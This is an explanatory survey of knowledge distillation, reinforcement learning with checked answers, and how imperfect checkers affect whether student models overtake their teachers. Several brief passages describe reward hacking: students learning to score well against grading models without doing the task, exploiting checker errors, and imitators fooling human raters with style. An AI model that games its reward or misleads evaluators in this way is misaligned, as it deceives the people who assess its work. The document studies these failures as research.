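# Student models overtaking their teachers where answers can only be partly checked

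## Teachers, students and the range from exact answers to pure judgment

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as an expensive one. Whether the student can overtake the teacher, meaning do better on new tasks, is less settled. It depends largely on whether anything other than the teacher can tell the student's right answers from its wrong ones.

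In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer, which carry more information than the correct label alone. In one speech-recognition experiment, a model trained on plain labels with only 3% of the data got 44.5% of test frames (short slices of audio) right. The same model got 57.0% when it learned from the teacher's probabilities on that 3%, close to the 58.9% that plain labels gave with all the data.

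With language models, the outputs are usually text. Suppose a developer asks the teacher for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the teacher writes a few lines of working that end in 5,050. Training then makes the student more likely to produce that text when asked the same question. If the teacher had ended with 5,000, the same training would have pushed the student towards 5,000 just as strongly.

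The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a large scale with its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and reported that these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers that can be checked, and it needs no teacher. The model attempts the same sum sixteen times, and a short program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 5,050 and 0 otherwise. If four attempts match, the group's average reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. A common training rule subtracts the average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right attempt a weight of about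 +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen attempts fail, or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the question contributes nothing to the update.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes using this rule, with sixteen attempts per question, to train R1-Zero. The engineers skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions. They asked the model to give mathematics answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find them, and they ran its code for competition problems against test cases. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

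### Why copying ties a student to its teacher

The two methods optimise different quantities. In on-policy distillation, a common modern form of copying, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(student ‖ teacher), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree everywhere, so a student that copied perfectly would make the same mistakes as its teacher.

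Reinforcement learning on checked answers maximises E[R(x, y)], the average reward R over the student's own answers y to a question x, in the notation of *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026). The teacher does not appear in that expression, so the objective does not limit the student to the teacher's level.

How much this matters depends on how often the teacher errs and how easy its errors are to spot. In *Verify Before You Distill*, the AllSpark Team (2026) drew ten answers from a teacher for each of 2,400 questions per subject and checked them all. On questions where fewer than half of the answers passed, the teacher's most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. This is partly expected, because the teacher mostly fails these questions. Stronger evidence is that the teacher's confidence barely separated the code questions it answered reliably from those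 it did not, scoring 0.51 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence was somewhat more useful in mathematics, scoring 0.73. A student trained to copy the teacher is rewarded for moving towards whatever the teacher finds most probable, so it picks up confident errors most easily.

According to a proposition in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small step towards the teacher brings the two models closer, but it raises the student's reward only if the teacher's preferences line up with the student's own chances of finishing the task from that point.

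A student model that imitates its teacher can also look better than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted automatic tests showed that the imitators had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the imitation data did not heavily cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy. These models are long out of date, but newer imitators can mislead human raters in the same way.

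A student trained to copy its teacher can still surpass it. This sometimes happens when the two share an architecture, which is known as the born-again setting. In the AllSpark Team's runs, students trained only to copy the teacher beat it on one code benchmark, OJBench, at both model sizes tested, by 1.1 and 0.4 points. These margins are small, and copying alone provides no way to identify which of the teacher's behaviors to drop.

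A checker let students overtake their teachers in the AllSpark Team's experiments, but not reliably or by much. During training, the teacher attempted each question three times. If at least two attempts passed the check, the student copied the teacher on that question; otherwise it learned from the checker alone. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the larger student scored 60.0% before training. Copying the teacher without this check raised its score to 60.2%, while copying with the check raised it to 64.0%, above the teacher's 62.7%. Students trained with the check beat their teachers in seven of fourteen comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. The smaller student scored 47.1% on LiveCodeBench, well short of its teacher's 53.3%.

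Developers keep using the teacher despite its errors because it provides so much information. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* that a teacher gives information about every possible next token, with no guarantee that its preferences lead to right answers, while a checker's verdict is tied to the outcome but is only one number for a whole response. Copying the teacher therefore brings a student quickly to roughly the teacher's level, but further improvement depends on the checker.

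### Checkers and their two errors

A checker, which many papers call a "verifier", is whatever decides whether an answer is right. It may be a test suite, a proof assistant, a grading model, a human reviewer or a laboratory experiment. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort automatic checkers into programs that compare a final answer with a key, programs that run the answer (for example, running code against its tests), and language models that read the answer and judge it.

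Any of these checkers can pass a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance (or false positive), or fail a right one, which is a false rejection (or false negative). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that fail. A program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as judges falsely accepted a response that consisted of a single colon.

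A false rejection withholds the reward for a good answer, so the student learns more slowly or learns to phrase its answers to suit the checker. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, which training then makes more likely.

Both terms depend on what counts as right. If a student reaches the correct answer of 5,050 through two mistakes that cancel, a checker that looks only at the number makes no error by that standard, but it has made a false acceptance if the developer wanted sound reasoning.

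### Five tasks

The table sets out five tasks in rough order from exact answers to judgment. The times are orders of magnitude for a single answer.

| Task | What the check covers | What it misses | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic answer | Whether the final number matches the key | The reasoning; right answers in an unexpected form | Under a second | Writing the key, once |
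| A bug fix with tests | Whether the program behaves properly on the inputs in the tests | Behaviour on all other inputs | Seconds to many minutes | Computing time; writing good tests |
| A written proof | Whether each step follows, so far as the reader can tell | Gaps that the reader overlooks | Hours, or much longer for hard work | Expert attention |
| A new material to synthesise | Whether a laboratory can make it and measure the predicted properties | Other routes to the same material; conditions that nobody measured | Days to months | Equipment, ingredients and staff |
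| An essay | Whether a reader approves of it | False statements that the reader does not look up | Minutes to read, far longer to fact-check | Readers, who may disagree |

Even arithmetic answers can be checked wrongly, though the errors are mostly harmless. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers in mathematics seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections on 500 competition problems and no false acceptances.

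Tests for a bug fix tend to err the other way. They cover only some of the situations a program may meet, so a patch can pass them and leave the bug in place. Gupta and Joshi audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects, and report that an automated attacker making repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also be slow to run. DeepSeek-AI wrote in 2025 that long evaluation times had kept it from using large-scale reinforcement learning much in software engineering, and that R1 had therefore not improved greatly on its predecessor there.

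Other mathematicians have traditionally checked written proofs, but people can check only so many. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, notes that a model can now generate a paper of any kind in minutes, while each submission takes hours of a reviewer's time. Developers commonly get around this in two ways. One is to replace the reader with a grading model, but such a model may respond to how an argument sounds. In one experiment in the Gupta and Joshi survey, a student trained against a model that scored individual reasoning steps, and 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. The other way is to ask for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program checks every step. The program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

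An experiment on a new material is harder to dispute than a reader's opinion, but experiments produce few results. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million checked answers (10,400 steps with 512 answers each). A laboratory that tested ten candidate materials every day would need more than 1,400 years to match that. A successful synthesis is strong evidence that the material can exist, but a failed one may only mean that the furnace was too cool, so experiments can also wrongly reject good ideas.

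The essay sits at the pure-judgment end of the range because people do not agree on what a right answer would be. The speed of a check is a poor guide to a task's place in the range. A language model can grade the essay in seconds, but its grades track quality only loosely, while the slow check on the material tracks quality closely. DeepSeek-AI could not build a dependable reward for writing. For such tasks it relied on human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because a student trained for long against a model's grades tends to find ways to score well without doing the task.

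### Wei's argument that checkable tasks are trainable tasks

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) bases a prediction on this range in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but a moment to confirm, and a site like Instagram takes a team years to build, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. He proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He reasons that a way of checking solutions is all one needs to set up reinforcement learning.

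Wei lists five properties that make a task checkable in the sense he needs:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely (he calls this low noise).
- The check can rank solutions by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

He adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, they can check any number of attempts with little effort. He also gives examples of tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

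The arithmetic answer has the first four properties, and averaging over many questions gives a version of the fifth. A bug fix usually fails on noise and sometimes on speed. The written proof and the new material both fail on speed and volume. The essay fails on the first property, which is the hardest to fix with money or preparation.

Wei's evidence is that the popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. The trend is real, but he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore consists almost entirely of tasks that researchers picked because they could check them, so it supports optimism about those tasks but gives little information about others. He also doesn't measure anything that would justify the word "proportional". The fourth property treats noise as a single quantity,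 but Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than its rate, because random errors mostly slow a student down while errors that it can learn to trigger may wreck the training.

### The reply that checking is not easier in general

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a LessWrong post, disputes an intuition that often underlies arguments like Wei's, that checking an answer is easier than producing one. People who think about computational complexity get used to problems whose solutions are easy to confirm and hard to find, such as guessing a password. But these problems belong to the class NP, which by definition includes only problems with easily checked solutions, so the intuition amounts to the claim that checking is easier than producing wherever checking is easy.

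The post's counterexample uses computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains the proof. A commenter offered a less extreme example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone given only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

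Several commenters thought the example proved little about practical work, since a person who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for another. One added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that fraud investigators often need only a fraction of the fraudster's effort. The post's author answered that reviewing seems easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every flaw. Checking becomes hard when the claim covers all possible inputs and when somebody is searching for a case that will fool the checker. The commenter replied that security holes may be hard to find but are usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out, so AI systems could do the searching. Another participant objected that confirming many flaws never shows that none remain.

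This is consistent with Wei, who grants that some tasks take longer to check than to do and whose law applies only when checking is easy. But the post undermines the hope that most valuable tasks will turn out to be easy to check. Its point about adversaries applies especially to training, because reinforcement learning makes whatever the checker accepts more likely, including wrong answers the checker fails to catch, whether or not anyone intends this. Rejecting every answer that is not obviously right guards against this, but it also rejects good answers that are hard to follow, which may include those in which a student has gone beyond its teacher.

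A student model with an answer key can improve a great deal without a teacher to copy, as R1-Zero did, but a reader's approval alone gives it little to learn from. Much of the work people would like to hand to AI lies between these two cases. In proofs, laboratory science and software with partial tests, a check exists but is incomplete, slow or expensive. How far can a student surpass its teacher in such work?

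## How a student model gets past its teacher

Developers combine a teacher with a checker in four main ways. They can train the student only on teacher answers that pass the check, or let it learn from its own checked attempts after it has finished copying the teacher. Newer methods use the teacher to indicate the direction of improvement, without training the student to match it. Some developers also merge several specialised teachers into one student. Any of these methods can produce a student that overtakes its teacher, but their gains stop at different points. In the model sizes below, "B" means billion parameters.

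### Keeping only the answers that pass

Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem in 40% of its attempts. A student that copied it perfectly would also succeed 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the developer has the teacher attempt the problem eight times and trains the student only on the attempts that pass a checker. If the attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the student has at least one correct solution to learn from with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98.3%, and is never trained on a wrong one. The filtered solutions are more accurate than the teacher's attempts as a whole because the checker adds information the teacher could not supply about which attempts were right.

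If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance falls quickly as problems get harder.

| Teacher's success rate per attempt | At least one right answer in 8 attempts | At least one right answer in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

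With more attempts, which take more computing and checking, a teacher can produce a correct solution to a problem it solves 1% of the time, but not to one it never solves. The data also contains more solutions to problems the teacher solves more often, since eight attempts yield an average of 3.2 correct solutions to the 40% problem and 0.08 to the 1% problem. Filtering can make a student more reliable than its teacher on problems the teacher can sometimes solve, but it doesn't help with the rest.

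*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train an 8B student with a weaker 4B teacher on competition mathematics, logic puzzles about who is lying, and string manipulation. One method was filtering, which trained the student only on teacher solutions that had passed the check. The filtered student averaged 48.6%, compared with 44.0% for the teacher and 13.2% for the student before training. Reinforcement learning with the checker but no teacher brought the same student to 45.4%, about three points less than filtering.

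Filtering does much less when the teacher and student are the same model. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5B mathematics model answer 7,500 training questions 256 times each, then trained it on up to eight of its own correct answers per question. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on new ones. Training it instead on correct answers from a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new questions by 11.6 points. Both sets of answers were correct, so the second set must have had some quality that a right-or-wrong check does not detect.

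### Letting the student make its own attempts

To find solutions that its teacher never writes, a student needs to make its own attempts and have them checked. Copying or filtering the teacher's answers cannot add such solutions to the training data. Reinforcement learning removes that limit because the student writes the answers itself.

The student also struggles to learn from questions it rarely solves. If it solves a question 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and a group without a success produces no update. Developers therefore usually have the student copy the teacher first. If copying raises its success rate on that question to 20%, then 83% of groups contain at least one success that reinforcement learning can use.

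Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, tested this order with a 1.7B student and an 8B teacher. They first improved the teacher by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. The student then learned from the teacher's written solutions, and then from the probabilities the teacher assigned to the student's own writing. In one set of runs, they saved half of the checked problems for a final stage of reinforcement learning on the student. That stage raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 75.4% to 78.5%. The same number of extra updates on problems already used added only 0.3 points, so the gain came from fresh checked problems. A student trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 75.9%.

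The same experiments compared ways to use a limited supply of checked problems. Using all of them to train the teacher and then copying it gave 79.3%, against 78.5% for splitting them between teacher and student. With standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9 points, those results are hard to tell apart. Skipping the teacher's reinforcement learning was clearly worse, at 71.5%, which is below the student trained alone. The pattern held with Llama models, where using a bigger teacher did not make up for skipping its reinforcement learning. Copying an off-the-shelf 70B teacher took an 8B student to 55.4%, while reinforcement learning on the student alone gave 59.8% and copying the same teacher after its own reinforcement learning gave 62.1%. None of these methods took the 1.7B student past its 8B teacher, which scored 88.4% on MATH.

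Reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability. Kim and colleagues separate accuracy, the chance of being right in one attempt, from capability, the chance of being right at least once in many attempts. On 500 test problems, reinforcement learning raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 60.6% to 74.2%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts went from 97.2% to 97.0%. A 3B model gained 8.7 points of accuracy and no capability. The gains came on questions that the model already solved fairly often. After training, the 1.5B model no longer solved three of the 18 problems that it had previously solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to groups of attempts that are all wrong, which leave easier questions to drive nearly every update and crowd out the rare right answers to hard ones.

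This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because a model that already solves 97.2% of 500 problems has only 14 left to show new capability on. The experiments also covered only small models and mathematics, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same limit for a 7B model and gives evidence that distillation from a stronger teacher can exceed it.

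Kim and colleagues investigated why distillation can do this by comparing two 1.5B students. One was the smallest of the students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. They trained the other on correct answers from a 32B teacher, using only questions that the student could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. Their student's accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but its capability did not improve, and it lost the ability to solve seven of the same 18 hard problems. DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the model it started from. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends capability only when it brings in new knowledge.

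That conclusion is plausible, but this comparison isn't enough to establish it. The AIME set has 30 problems, so the gap is only four problems. The two students also saw different amounts of data, at most 30,000 answers in the filtered set against about 800,000 in DeepSeek's. Still, both halves of the result suggest that a stronger teacher widens what the student can sometimes do, and the checker makes the student do those things reliably. If so, a student overtakes its teacher mainly by becoming reliable at things the teacher does only occasionally.

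### Using the teacher as a direction

Copying tends to stall once the student gets close to its teacher. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), students trained with on-policy distillation improved quickly, then plateaued or sometimes declined. Giving the student eight attempts per question instead of one made little difference. Combining copying and reinforcement learning objectives in equal parts also led to a decline late in training, perhaps because the copying objective kept pulling the student back.

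One way round this starts from the fact that many teachers are themselves products of reinforcement learning. A developer who holds both the finished teacher and the model it started from can compare them, and the difference shows which way the checker pushed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, have the student continue in that direction. Their training target is

log π(student) = log π(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [log π(teacher) − log π(before)],

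where π is the probability that a model gives to an answer and "before" is the reference model, here the one from which the teacher started. With λ = 1 this is ordinary copying. Suppose that reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for some token from 20% to 40%. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, λ = 1.25 sets the student's target at about 46% and λ = 1.5 at about 52%.

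Trained with λ = 1.25, a student that started from the same 4B model as its teacher scored 48.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, against the teacher's 46.0%, and 62.1% on three code benchmarks, against 61.2%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so undertraining of the teacher does not fully explain the student's lead. However, Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after seeing scores on these same benchmarks, which may have inflated the student's small leads.

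This stage uses no checker. The student extrapolates from verdicts the teacher received earlier, and nothing in the training shows when it has gone too far. At λ = 1.5 the results became unstable and sometimes got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student had begun to favor tokens whose probability ratios were large because of bias, not because the tokens were useful.

Park and colleagues keep the checker in the loop and start with a teacher smaller than the student. That arrangement interests developers of the largest models because, as *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, they have no larger teacher to learn from. Their student attempts a question, and the checker's verdict produces an update g, which is a set of small pushes on the scores of the possible next tokens. They also compute d, the direction in which reinforcement learning moved the small teacher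 at the same point in the text. The update that they apply is

g′ = g + λ(d · g)d, with λ = 0.5.

This makes the part of g that lies along d one and a half times as large and leaves the rest unchanged. If the part along d is 2, it becomes 3. If it is −2, meaning that the checker rewards a move against the teacher's direction, it becomes −3, so the method also strengthens departures from the teacher that the checker rewards. The method phases in this second effect gradually, because early departures are less reliable. If g is zero, g′ is also zero, so the teacher can speed up the student's learning but cannot give it a new goal.

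In mathematics, a 4B teacher scored 38.7% on average and the 8B student started at 26.0%. Copying the teacher and reinforcement learning alone each raised the student to 39.4%, while this method raised it to 51.9%. On logic puzzles, even a half-trained teacher that solved only 29% led to a student that solved about 88%. The students' mathematics scores are averages over five points during 150 updates, so they reflect how fast a student learned as well as how well it finished. Reinforcement learning alone also slightly outscored the teacher, as one might expect of a student twice the teacher's size. The teacher mainly sped up learning, and the student matched the teacher's score with 33–67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone needed. The teacher's influence also faded during training, as the student's updates became nearly perpendicular to the teacher's direction.

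Wang and colleagues use the teacher to assign credit to individual tokens within an answer. When an attempt succeeds, each token's update is scaled up or down according to how much more or less probability the teacher gives that token than the student does. Failed attempts get the ordinary penalty. Applying the teacher's weights to failures too lowered the score by 8.8 points, because the heaviest penalties then fell on the tokens the teacher favoured and drove the student away from it. With the weights applied only to successes, a 4B student rose from 46.3% to 58.96% across ten mathematics benchmarks, against 58.98% for its 8B teacher. It was ahead on five of the ten, level on one and behind on four. Its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench also rose, from 44.5% to 56.0%, although it was trained only on mathematics questions.

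Wang and colleagues also found that the share of questions on which every attempt failed dropped faster than under reinforcement learning alone. They take this as a sign that the student was learning to solve problems it previously could not. But the groups of attempts are small. A student that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, so a question can leave the all-failed group even if the student could already solve it occasionally. Kim and colleagues' test with 256 attempts is stricter.

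Related work is converging on the same idea, that a teacher's advice should count only where it helps the particular student. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each token the teacher recommends by how much it improves the student's chance of success, and reports gains on mathematics, code and medical questions. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's usefulness to a 1.7B student depended less on the teacher's strength than on whether its probabilities separated the student's right attempts from its wrong ones.

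### Merging several specialised teachers

A developer can train one specialist model for mathematics and another for code, then use them to teach a single student, sending each training question to the specialist in its subject. A student that only matched each specialist in that specialist's subject would still do better across the full range of subjects than any one of them.

Yang and colleagues merged a 4B mathematics specialist and a 4B code specialist back into the model both had started from. With plain copying, the merged student scored 46.4% in mathematics and 60.6% in code, close to the specialists' 46.0% and 61.2%. With extrapolation, it scored 47.7% and 62.0%, slightly higher than both specialists.

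Park and colleagues got much larger margins by merging four 4B specialists, each trained on a different kind of puzzle, into an 8B student. The specialists averaged 44.7%. The student scored 43.1% when it copied them and 47.7% when it trained by reinforcement learning on the mixed puzzles without teachers. Using the specialists as directions raised its score to 58.8%, and it beat the relevant specialist by 7.7 to 23.2 points on every kind of puzzle.

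The two methods would suit different domains. Park and colleagues' method requires checking every attempt the student makes while merging. Yang and colleagues' method requires no checks at that stage, so a developer could use slow or expensive checks on one small specialist and merge it later, though this risks extrapolating from that specialist's mistakes.

### Student size and the exactness of the check

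Across these experiments, the student's size relative to its teacher largely predicts whether it overtakes the teacher. The table gives accuracy in mathematics. The benchmarks differ between papers, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Teacher | Student | Source | Teacher's score | Student's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 1.7B | Yang and colleagues | 59.7 | 25.4 | −34.3 |
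| 30B | 4B | Yang and colleagues | 59.7 | 45.3 | −14.4 |
| 8B | 1.7B | Wang and colleagues | 59.0 | 46.5 | −12.5 |
| 8B | 1.7B | Sang and colleagues | 88.4 | 79.3 | −9.1 |
| 8B | 4B | Wang and colleagues | 59.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| 4B | 4B | Yang and colleagues | 46.0 | 48.0 | +2.0 |
| 4B | 8B | Park and colleagues | 38.7 | 51.9 | +13.2 |

The students in the top four rows are small, cheap versions of large models, which is what most developers want from distillation, and none of them came close to its teacher. Students clearly overtake their teachers when they are at least as large, as they would be when an older model trains its successor. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly found that a larger teacher improved the student's best true score only until the teacher was about the student's size.

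All of these models are small by current standards, and the checks on their answers were close to exact, usually a program comparing the final answer with a key. Code is a partial exception, since tests can miss bugs. On code, Park and colleagues' 14B student scored 40.1% against its 8B teacher's 38.2%, a much smaller margin than in mathematics, although the ratio of model sizes was nearly the same. The incomplete check may be part of the reason, but the benchmarks and starting models also differed.

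A student can still improve when the check is less exact. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses a judge model in place of the answer key on problems that have no verified answers. The judge reads the student's reasoning and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct, and the reward is computed from the probabilities of those two words. If "yes" gets 80% and "no" 20%, the reward is 0.8 at the standard setting. Scores below a threshold count as zero. With an 8B judge, this signal agreed with the answer key 88% of the time on one set of grade-school problems and 93% on another. Students under 1B scored 5 to 10 points higher when trained on both judged and verified problems than on verified problems alone, and a 6.7B student scored about 1.5 points higher.

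A judge of this kind makes the student less dependent on its teacher, because the judge only has to recognise a good solution, not write one. But the reported gain is over students trained on verified answers, not over the judge. Shen and colleagues also found that mixing in verified problems helped keep the judge's rewards stable, and in some domains developers have few verified answers.

An imperfect checker does the most harm on hard problems. If a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 7% of the accepted answers are wrong on a problem the teacher solves 40% of the time, and about 83% are wrong on a problem the teacher solves 1% of the time. The filtered data is therefore least accurate where a student has the most room to overtake its teacher, even before the student learns to exploit the checker's errors or copies such tricks from its teacher.

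Slow checks are a separate difficulty because reinforcement learning needs many attempts to find a rare success. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of one success. Checking them with a ten-minute test suite takes 50 hours of computing, which a developer can spread over many machines, but a laboratory running ten experiments a day would need a month for that one problem. When so few checks are available, Sang and colleagues' results support using them on the strongest model available. This raises the level a student can reach by copying, but does not by itself take the student beyond that level.

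## Measuring how often a checker is wrong

A student that trains on filtered answers learns from whatever the checker accepts, so a developer needs to know how many of the accepted answers are right. That depends on the share p of attempts that are right, the share T of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false acceptance rate F:

right share of accepted answers = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

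Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 attempts are right, 475 right answers and 100 wrong ones pass, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. If only 2% of the attempts are right, the same checker passes 19 right answers and 196 wrong ones, and the share drops to 9% because wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 49 to 1. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 0.1% lets through about one wrong answer alongside the 19 right ones, which raises the share to 95%.

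The table gives the right share of accepted answers for a checker that accepts 95% of right answers.

| Attempts that are right | False acceptance 20% | False acceptance 1% | False acceptance 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 9% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% | 49% |

Problems too hard for the teacher fall in the lower rows, so a checker good enough to bring a student up to its teacher's level may be useless for taking it further.

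False rejection has little effect on the share of accepted answers that are right. If the checker accepted every right answer instead of 95% of them, that share would rise only from 8.8% to 9.3%. But false rejection does mean that more attempts are needed. On the problem where 2% of attempts are right, a checker that accepts 5% of right answers and no wrong ones passes only one attempt in 1,000. This works well when attempts and checks are plentiful, but poorly when they are scarce. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a case in which a software agent had one attempt at each bug. Screening its patches with a grading model cut the share of bugs it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again.

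### Why more attempts do not rescue a loose checker

Suppose a system makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar shows that its chance of being right is the share from the formula above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that any one attempt passes the check. This multiplier approaches 1 as N grows, so the share is a ceiling. On the 2% problem with 20% false acceptance, going from 8 attempts to 256 raises the chance of being right from 7.6% to 8.8%, which is about the ceiling. With 0.1% false acceptance, the same increase raises it from 14.2% to 94.6%.

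A developer whose checker gives a score can try raising the pass mark. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this helps on a single question. As the pass mark rises, fewer wrong answers pass, but fewer right ones do too. Plotting T against F for every possible pass mark gives the checker's ROC curve, a standard tool for studying detectors. They prove that if F and T reach zero together, accuracy with unlimited attempts approaches

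T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p),

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at its strictest end. This slope measures how much more often right answers than wrong ones earn the very highest scores. To reach 95% on the 2% problem, it would have to be about 930. The ceiling disappears if some pass mark lets through a few right answers and no wrong ones. Choosing the highest-scoring answer out of N leads to the same limit as raising the pass mark.

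The limit depends only on the strict end of the curve, so results with a few attempts do not reveal it. On one grade-school mathematics question, Dorner and colleagues found that different grading models gave almost the same accuracy when choosing among up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged when they chose among more. They prove that, without further assumptions about the checker, the same early results could lead to any final accuracy from 0 to 100%.

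The ceiling probably applies to training as well. Dorner and colleagues study reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. They show that as the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero, the optimal trained model produces only the starting model's accepted answers, in the same proportions. Real training may not reach that optimum, but the result is a reason to expect the same limit.

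### Auditing a sample of answers

Measuring the two rates requires comparing the checker with something more reliable. For mathematics, this may be an answer key the checker does not see; for code, a longer test suite; and for a written proof, an expert.

Suppose a student model writes 1,000 answers, and the checker accepts 400 and rejects 600. An expert re-marks a random tenth of each group and finds that 4 of the 40 accepted answers are wrong and 6 of the 60 rejected answers are right. Scaled up to all 1,000 answers, this gives 40 wrong and 360 right answers accepted, and 60 right and 540 wrong answers rejected. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, is 40 out of 580, or 6.9%. The false rejection rate, the share of right answers that it rejects, is 60 out of 420, or 14.3%. The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers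 that are wrong, which is 10% here.

During training, a second model can replace the expert. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, send a random fraction of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small grading model. They scale up the number it judges correct to estimate how many answers were wrongly rejected, and they treat every accepted answer as right. In the example above, this gives a false rejection rate of 60 out of 460, or 13.0%, which is close enough. The method works because rule-based checkers of mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, so it would not suit a partial test suite.

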